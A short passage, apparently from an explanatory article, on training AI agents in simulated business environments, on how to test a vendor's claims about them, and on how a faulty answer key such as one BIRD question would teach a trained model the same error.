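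It is hard to tell how much the leading models already depend on such training, because their developers seldom publish what they train on. The existence of a test doesn't show that anyone has trained on it. Checking a seller's claim that its simulated office will produce more capable agents requires comparing a model trained in that office with the same model trained without it, including on tasks outside the office. If practising refunds and sales calls made a model better at planning a laboratory experiment, business software would have contributed to its general ability.

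Errors in the answers would matter more in training than in testing. A wrong answer key lowers an agent's score in a test, but in training it rewards the agent for making the same mistake. A model trained on the faulty BIRD question would learn to count kindergarten pupils among those in grades 1 to 12, and might repeat the error in a school's real reports.
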